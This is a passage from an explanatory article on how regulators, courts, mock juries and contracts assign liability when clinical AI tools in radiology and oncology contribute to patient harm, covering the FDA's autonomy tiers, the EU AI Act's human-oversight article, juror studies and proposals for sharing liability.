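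The FDA's discussion paper proposes ranking devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. A copilot would rank below an autonomous system for independence, but a copilot that recommends chemotherapy could still rank high for potential harm. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as less directive, according to the consultancy Innolitics (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The proposed tests for AI agents include whether they stop for a human before taking an irreversible action. The proposals are not binding, and the FDA took comments on them until 19 October.

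### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
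- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system.

The extent of these measures depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Another article requires hospitals and other organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties cover knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene, three of the four conditions for effective review that van de Sande and colleagues set out. Neither article mentions the fourth, which is time. An oncologist with two minutes for each summary could still miss most omissions, even if trained and able to override the output. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may not achieve much either, since wrong advice misled even doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy.

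Article 14 does not require a person to review every output. A system that works alone, as ChestLink and DERM can, might comply if staff monitor its results and can stop it.

The Act covers more clinical software than the American rules do. Browne Jacobson's *EU AI Act application for high-risk AI medical devices delayed* (2026) includes medical devices that support clinical decisions among the high-risk systems, so a tool stays in that category even when a doctor makes the decision. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that purely ancillary AI features within a device may fall outside the category unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

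The AI Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them by a year. MedTech Europe, an industry body, had asked for a delay, according to its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. It did not get separate treatment for medical technology, so manufacturers will have to comply with both the Act and medical device law. Machinery makers, by contrast, received what Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* calls a full exemption from the Act's direct application.

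The duties could still change before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate reform of device law, and Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) warns that it might exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements. Article 14 would then not cover most tools that radiologists and oncologists use.

### One missed lung cancer, four versions

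None of these rules determines who pays when a patient is harmed. Suppose a man's chest CT shows a small nodule, but the scan is reported as normal. Fourteen months later, he learns that he has lung cancer that has spread. In an American malpractice case, he would have to show that his care fell below the accepted professional standard and that this made his outcome worse. The nodule and the delay are the same in all four versions below.

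| What happened | The patient's best argument | The best defence |
|---|---|---|
| AI marked the nodule and the radiologist dismissed it | The software pointed to the cancer and she ignored it | Most such marks are false alarms |
| AI and the radiologist both missed it | A competent radiologist would have seen it | Software built to find nodules missed it too |
| The hospital used no AI | A competent radiologist would have seen it | Competent radiologists miss some nodules like this |
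| AI cleared the scan alone | No doctor looked at the scan | The software misses no more cancers than radiologists do |

If the radiologist dismissed the AI's correct mark, the patient's lawyer can show the jury an image with the cancer circled, but the jury won't see the false alarms she dismissed that week. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected about half of the safety net's alerts, so rejecting an alert can hardly be negligent in itself.

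When the clinician and the software both miss the nodule, the software's failure to flag it helps her defence by suggesting that the nodule was hard to see. But the missing flag may also have contributed to her mistake, as it seemed to for the NHS readers in the eye-tracking study.

If the hospital used no AI, the case is an ordinary malpractice claim, at least for now. As more hospitals adopt nodule software, lawyers may argue that a competent hospital would have used it.

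In the last version, the software works alone, so there is no radiologist to take the blame for its mistake. The patient would have to sue the hospital that chose to use it this way, the software's manufacturer, or both. One missed cancer wouldn't show that the software was defective, because every test misses some. He would have a stronger case if the hospital had used it on patients outside its approved purpose, or if the manufacturer had known that it missed this kind of nodule. To find out whether either was true, he would need records that only the hospital and the manufacturer hold.

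### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how people judge such cases. For their 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, 1,334 US adults read a short account of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. AZmed's *AI Radiology Reduces Errors and Transparency Reduces Lawsuits*, from a company that sells radiology AI, gives these results:

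| | AI found it, radiologist missed it | Both missed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lung cancer: held the radiologist liable | 78.7% | 63.5% |
| Brain bleed: held the radiologist liable | 72.9% | 50.0% |

If the participants were evenly divided among the five versions of each case, about 133 people read each version. The gap for lung cancer would then be 15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 4 to 26, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is uncertain.

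Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that a radiologist who overlooks something AI found may also be worse off legally than one who had no AI. The study did not test cases in which AI alone had cleared the scan.

People were more lenient when they knew about the software's mistakes, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports. The share of participants who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent when they learned that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms. Such disclosure may not always protect radiologists, because dismissing an alert could look reckless if people knew that only 2 percent were false. Despite the title of AZmed's article, the study measured opinions about invented cases, not the number of lawsuits.

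In a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in 2026, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan. The error and the patient's brain damage were the same in every version, but the number of times he reviewed the scan varied. Nearly 75 percent thought he had failed in his duty when he reviewed it once, compared with 53 percent when he reviewed it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

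Brian Sheppard, a law professor who co-wrote the study, told Radiology Business that such results could help hospitals choose a workflow or decide whether to settle a case. Having the radiologist make his first review before seeing the AI's output might also prevent some errors, but the experiment measured only how jurors judged him. Real juries also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second review would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

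### The safest choice for the radiologist

These results give radiologists a reason to follow up whatever the AI marks. Suppose software marks nodules in 100 patients, five of whom have cancer. A radiologist using her own judgement orders further tests for 30, including four of the five with cancer. If she fears a lawsuit over a missed cancer, she can order tests for all 100, which finds one more cancer but sends 69 more healthy people for scans or biopsies. Testing everyone might be right if the test is a harmless scan in three months and wrong if it is a needle biopsy through the chest wall, but the radiologist's legal risk is similar in both cases.

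A radiologist faces less legal pressure to question a scan that the AI marks as normal. If she agrees with the software and both are wrong, jurors are somewhat less likely to hold her liable. However, 63.5 percent still held the radiologist liable for missing the lung cancer, so she can't protect herself simply by deferring to the AI.

Radiologists who practice defensively would override the AI less often, both when it is right and when it raises a false alarm. This deference would weaken the assumption behind the American exemption, that professionals do not rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover image-reading tools, but an oncologist using a treatment tool could feel the same pressure to defer. If the tool recommends a drug and she chooses another, the recommendation stays in the record, where a lawyer could find it.

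### A contract with no liability for the vendor

Who pays for a claim also depends on the contract between the practice and the software vendor. Larry Bilbrey said at a conference that OneOncology's contract with Anthropic places no liability on the vendor. This is one participant's account, and Gallagher does not quote the clause or include a response from Anthropic. Bilbrey expects the risk to shift to practices and providers as such terms become more common.

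Suppose a software update causes an AI summary to omit a gene test result. An oncologist approves the summary and prescribes the wrong drug, and her practice pays the patient $1 million. If the practice's contract with the vendor makes the practice liable for such errors, it would probably have to bear the whole amount. Otherwise, it might recover part of the money by proving that the update caused the omission. The patient never signed the contract, so she could usually still try to sue the vendor, but the vendor would argue that it supplied an aid and that the oncologist made the decision.

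Contracts also can't transfer every consequence. A vendor or insurer may pay damages but can't restore a clinician's licence. Puneeth Indurlal told the panel that the case of a lawyer punished for citing references invented by AI was a warning to clinicians about their licences.

### Ways to share liability

Ravi Parikh proposes that clinicians share liability with developers and perhaps health systems. Liability could be divided using the AMA's October framework, based on who controlled the system, knew of the risk and could have prevented the harm. In the lung cancer case, the radiologist would be responsible for dismissing an obvious nodule, the hospital for giving her too little time, and the developer for hiding a known weakness.

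This seems the fairest division, but it is expensive to apply. Each defendant has a reason to blame the others, and the patient may need experts to examine software logs before anyone pays him. A radiologist who had eight seconds for an image would also have to prove that she missed something because of the schedule rather than carelessness.

Another option is to make developers pay for harm caused by defective software without requiring the patient to prove negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, does this for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The patient must still show that the software was defective, although courts may presume a defect in some technically complex cases. Developers object that strict liability could raise prices or keep useful tools off the market. It could also encourage developers to require a clinician's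 approval for every output, so that they can blame the clinician when something goes wrong.

A health service could instead make hospitals responsible to the patient for all such errors. Hospitals choose the tools, set the schedules and can insure themselves. Patients would not have to work out who was at fault, and hospitals would have a reason to check whether clinicians' review works. Large hospitals could use their buying power to demand that vendors share the cost, but a practice with two oncologists could not, and one large claim might ruin it if its contract left the vendor with no liability.

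A compensation fund would avoid most disputes about fault. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, paid for by a tax on each dose. If an AI tool caused one compensable injury in 10,000 uses and the average payment was $300,000, a fee of $30 per use would cover the payments. That could be acceptable for a chemotherapy plan but too much for a routine chest X-ray. Someone would still have to decide whether the AI or the cancer caused the harm. A flat fee would also give developers little reason to reduce errors, so the fund would need to charge more for tools that cause more injuries.

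Lawmakers could also protect clinicians who record their own judgement before they see the AI's output and explain any later disagreement. That would reduce the pressure to follow every alert and encourage a workflow that may catch more errors. But "I reviewed the scan independently" could become another box to click, and a patient would then lose his claim against a radiologist who clicked it without looking at the scan.
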